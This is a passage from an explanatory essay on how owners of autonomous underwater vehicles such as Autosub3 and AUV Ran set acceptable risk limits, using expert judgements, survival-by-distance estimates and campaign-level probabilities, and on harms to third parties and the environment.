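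The responsible owner is a particular person or institution. In a company, Brito and colleagues would choose the chief financial officer. If a university bought the vehicle with a research grant, the owner is probably the lead scientist. For Autosub3, it was the centre's director. He based his limit on a financial calculation that included the vehicle's cost, how much use it had already given and how much risk he was willing to take.

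The third step was the hardest because the history of dives under ice shelves, with two losses from two vehicles, was too short to give a useful failure rate. But Autosub3 had a long record of faults in open water, so the team asked how likely each fault would have been to destroy the vehicle elsewhere. At first Gwyn Griffiths of the centre judged this alone. After critics objected that he was too close to the project, the team sent 63 faults to eight outside specialists.

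The experts were nearly unanimous about some failures. On one mission a recovery line came loose and jammed the propeller, and both the optimists and the pessimists thought this would almost certainly cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf. They agreed much less about a mission on which Autosub3 failed to home in on a signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the crew stopped it with an acoustic command.

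| Where the homing fault happens | Lowest and highest judgement of the chance of loss | Weighted average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% to 10% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Coastal water | 0.1% to 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Under sea ice | 1% to 50% | 15% | 6% |
| Under an ice shelf | 1% to 90% | 48% | 24% |

The two right-hand columns combine the same answers in different ways. The average gives more weight to experts who said they were confident. The logarithmic pool multiplies the judgements, so low values have more influence and a single zero makes the combined result zero. The team used the average because the experts had given many zeros. Both formulas are respectable, but the average was also the more cautious choice because its estimate of the danger was twice as high.

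### Survival by distance

To turn judgements about faults into a forecast, the team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients survive for a given time. Here distance takes the place of time:

*S(r) = the product of (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ) over all faults that occurred before distance r*

*S(r)* is the chance of surviving to distance *r*, *Pᵢ* is the experts' probability that fault *i* would have destroyed the vehicle, and *nᵢ* is the number of past missions still running when the fault occurred. For example, if 40 missions were still running when the homing fault occurred, the fault would multiply the chance of survival by 1 − 0.48/40, or about 0.99.

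In the optimistic version, the chance of surviving under an ice shelf falls by about ten percentage points over the first 30 kilometres but only by two over the next 70. Many faults show up early. If a vehicle has already covered 30 kilometres without trouble, its chance of surviving another 70 is therefore about

*0.88 / 0.90 ≈ 0.98*

The team could use this by having the vehicle cover those first kilometres in a place where a ship could still rescue it. Brito and colleagues call this the *monitoring distance*. Over this distance, people can review the vehicle's actions in time to intervene, which they cannot do later in the mission.

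### Six dives under Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009 the team took Autosub3 to the thinning Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica to find out how warm sea water was melting it from below. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) gives the figures for four possible sets of missions. The first estimates range from those of the optimistic experts to those of the pessimistic experts.

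| Set of missions | Director's limit | First estimate of loss | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, open water in front of the glacier | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, sea ice in front | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, open water in front | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, sea ice in front | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The first risk estimates were all well above the director's limit. The engineers redesigned a part that had failed on an earlier mission and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They then lengthened the monitoring distance until the estimate fell to the limit. The calculation also assumed that each successful mission would show the vehicle to be more reliable.

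These were real precautions, but the new estimates matched the limits exactly, so if the engineers had fixed less than they thought, the true risk was higher than the director had agreed to. Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that researchers had not examined how reliably experts can judge whether a repair will work.

The first three dives under the glacier went to plan. On the fourth, Autosub3 was 55 kilometres in when its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. It abandoned the mission and, despite its damaged nose, returned to the meeting point in open water. It had also found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the lead scientist wanted two more dives to map it.

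Three of the centre's specialists reassessed the risk because there was no time to consult the outside panel again. They judged that a collision like this one had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. They added this to the model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each further dive and 9% for both. The director approved both dives, and Autosub3 completed them after a test in open water. *Exploration beneath Pine Island Glacier using AUTOSUB3* puts the total under the ice at 510 kilometres in 94 hours.

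The vehicle's return is only weak evidence that the estimates were right. It had an 80% chance of coming back if the true risk of losing it during the campaign was 20%, and still a 40% chance if the risk was 60%.

### One dive and a whole campaign

The director set his limit for a set of missions, which matters more than it may seem. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each dive carries a 3% risk of loss and the dives are independent. The chance of losing the vehicle at some point in six dives is

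*1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17*

An owner who approves dives one at a time might accept a 3% risk for each without considering whether he would accept 17% for all six. To keep the total risk to 10%, he can accept only about 1.7% per dive. At 3% per dive, the risk remaining after three successful dives is about 9%, so he can reasonably decide again then, as the director did after the collision. Real dives are not fully independent, because wear carries over from one to the next and the crew makes repairs in between.

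A good record does not guarantee that a vehicle will return from its next dive. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* describes how the university's AUV Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days in 2022 and brought back the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. Ran returned to the region in January 2024 and completed several successful dives, but on the last one planned it failed to appear at the meeting point. *Underwater droid AUV Ran has gone missing under an Antarctic glacier* (2024) reports that the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration thinks Ran is very likely still deep under the Dotson shelf, but nobody knows what went wrong.

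The university had insured Ran, but the oceanographer Anna Wåhlin says in *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) that the university would need someone to cover the insurer's deductions and the rise in prices. A large donation has since paid for a successor, which is due in the winter of 2026–27 according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. An insured owner bears only part of a loss and may therefore accept a higher risk than an owner who would have to pay for a new vehicle alone.

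### What the director could know

If Autosub3 had not come back from its fourth dive, the director would have met the control condition for responsibility, because he could have refused the campaign and his limit had already forced the engineers to change their plans. He would also have met much of the knowledge condition, because he knew what kind of loss to expect, roughly how likely it was and which faults the experts feared most. Not knowing which fault would cause the loss would not excuse him, as in the case of the geologists and the nests.

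He would not necessarily have deserved blame for losing the vehicle, because anyone who accepts a 20% risk on five such campaigns should expect to lose a vehicle on about one of them. Critics would have to look at how he reached the decision. The procedure leaves a record of that, as Devitt's advance control directives would, and its figures can be checked against later experience.

However, the director's knowledge had a serious gap, because the engineers had built their model from faults in open water. Such a record gives little indication of how often collision avoidance will fail beneath jagged ice. A monitoring distance in open water cannot reveal this either, so the risk deep under the ice may not level off as the survival curve suggests. The director could have known that there might be faults no expert had imagined, even if he could not have known what they were, and this was a good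 reason to ask for an estimate below his limit.

When one expert gives a fault a 1% chance of destroying the vehicle and another gives it 90%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the average doesn't show which. Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that people with more technical expertise are no better at giving unbiased estimates. An owner who sees only the final figure may think the engineers know the risk much more precisely than they do. To understand the risk he is accepting, he also needs to see how far apart the experts were and which assumptions lowered the estimate.

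### People who accepted nothing

The procedure limits only the probability of losing the vehicle, and the owner sets that limit on financial grounds. This is reasonable as long as the vehicle is all that anyone stands to lose.

If a robot submarine sinks or gets stuck under an Antarctic ice shelf, its batteries stay there. Autosub3 weighs 2.4 tonnes and carries about 5,000 D-cell batteries, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2010). The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty requires operators to take batteries away with them and to assess an activity's environmental effects before it begins. Operators can't remove batteries from a vehicle they can't find, which makes the assessment more important. A director who accepts a 20% chance of losing the vehicle also accepts a 20% chance of leaving the batteries behind, but a calculation of the vehicle's value doesn't include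 that harm.

Ran had gone on about ten expeditions in five years, and its loss also forced the researchers who would have used it next to wait or change their plans. They have less cause for complaint than someone injured by a machine, and some of them may have wanted the risky dive themselves. The director can fairly weigh their interests against the value of a discovery such as the ridge, though the financial formula is of little use for this.

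Away from the ice, the procedure could miss the harm altogether. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a commander who sends a fleet of underwater vehicles across a stretch of ocean, where they might accidentally damage a protected reef or enter another country's waters. A vehicle that scrapes a reef and returns with a few scratches counts as a success by the Autosub3 standard. So does one that strays into foreign territorial waters and returns unnoticed, even though the law of the sea requires underwater vehicles passing through those waters to travel on the surface and show their flag.

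For such a mission, the team would need a separate estimate for each kind of harm to others, and a limit on each that the owner does not set alone. The owner can accept the loss of his own vehicle, but he cannot give up another state's rights or decide how much damage to a protected reef is acceptable, even if he volunteers to answer for the mission. The coastal state could grant or refuse permission, and the authority that protects the reef could close the area or set conditions.

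The planners could then turn those conditions into a route. An AUV's position error grows while it is submerged, as Perseverance's does between fixes, so late in the mission the route needs a wider margin around a reef or a border. If the error grows too large to ensure that the vehicle stays clear of them, it should turn back or, in open water, surface and signal for help while a ship can still reach it.
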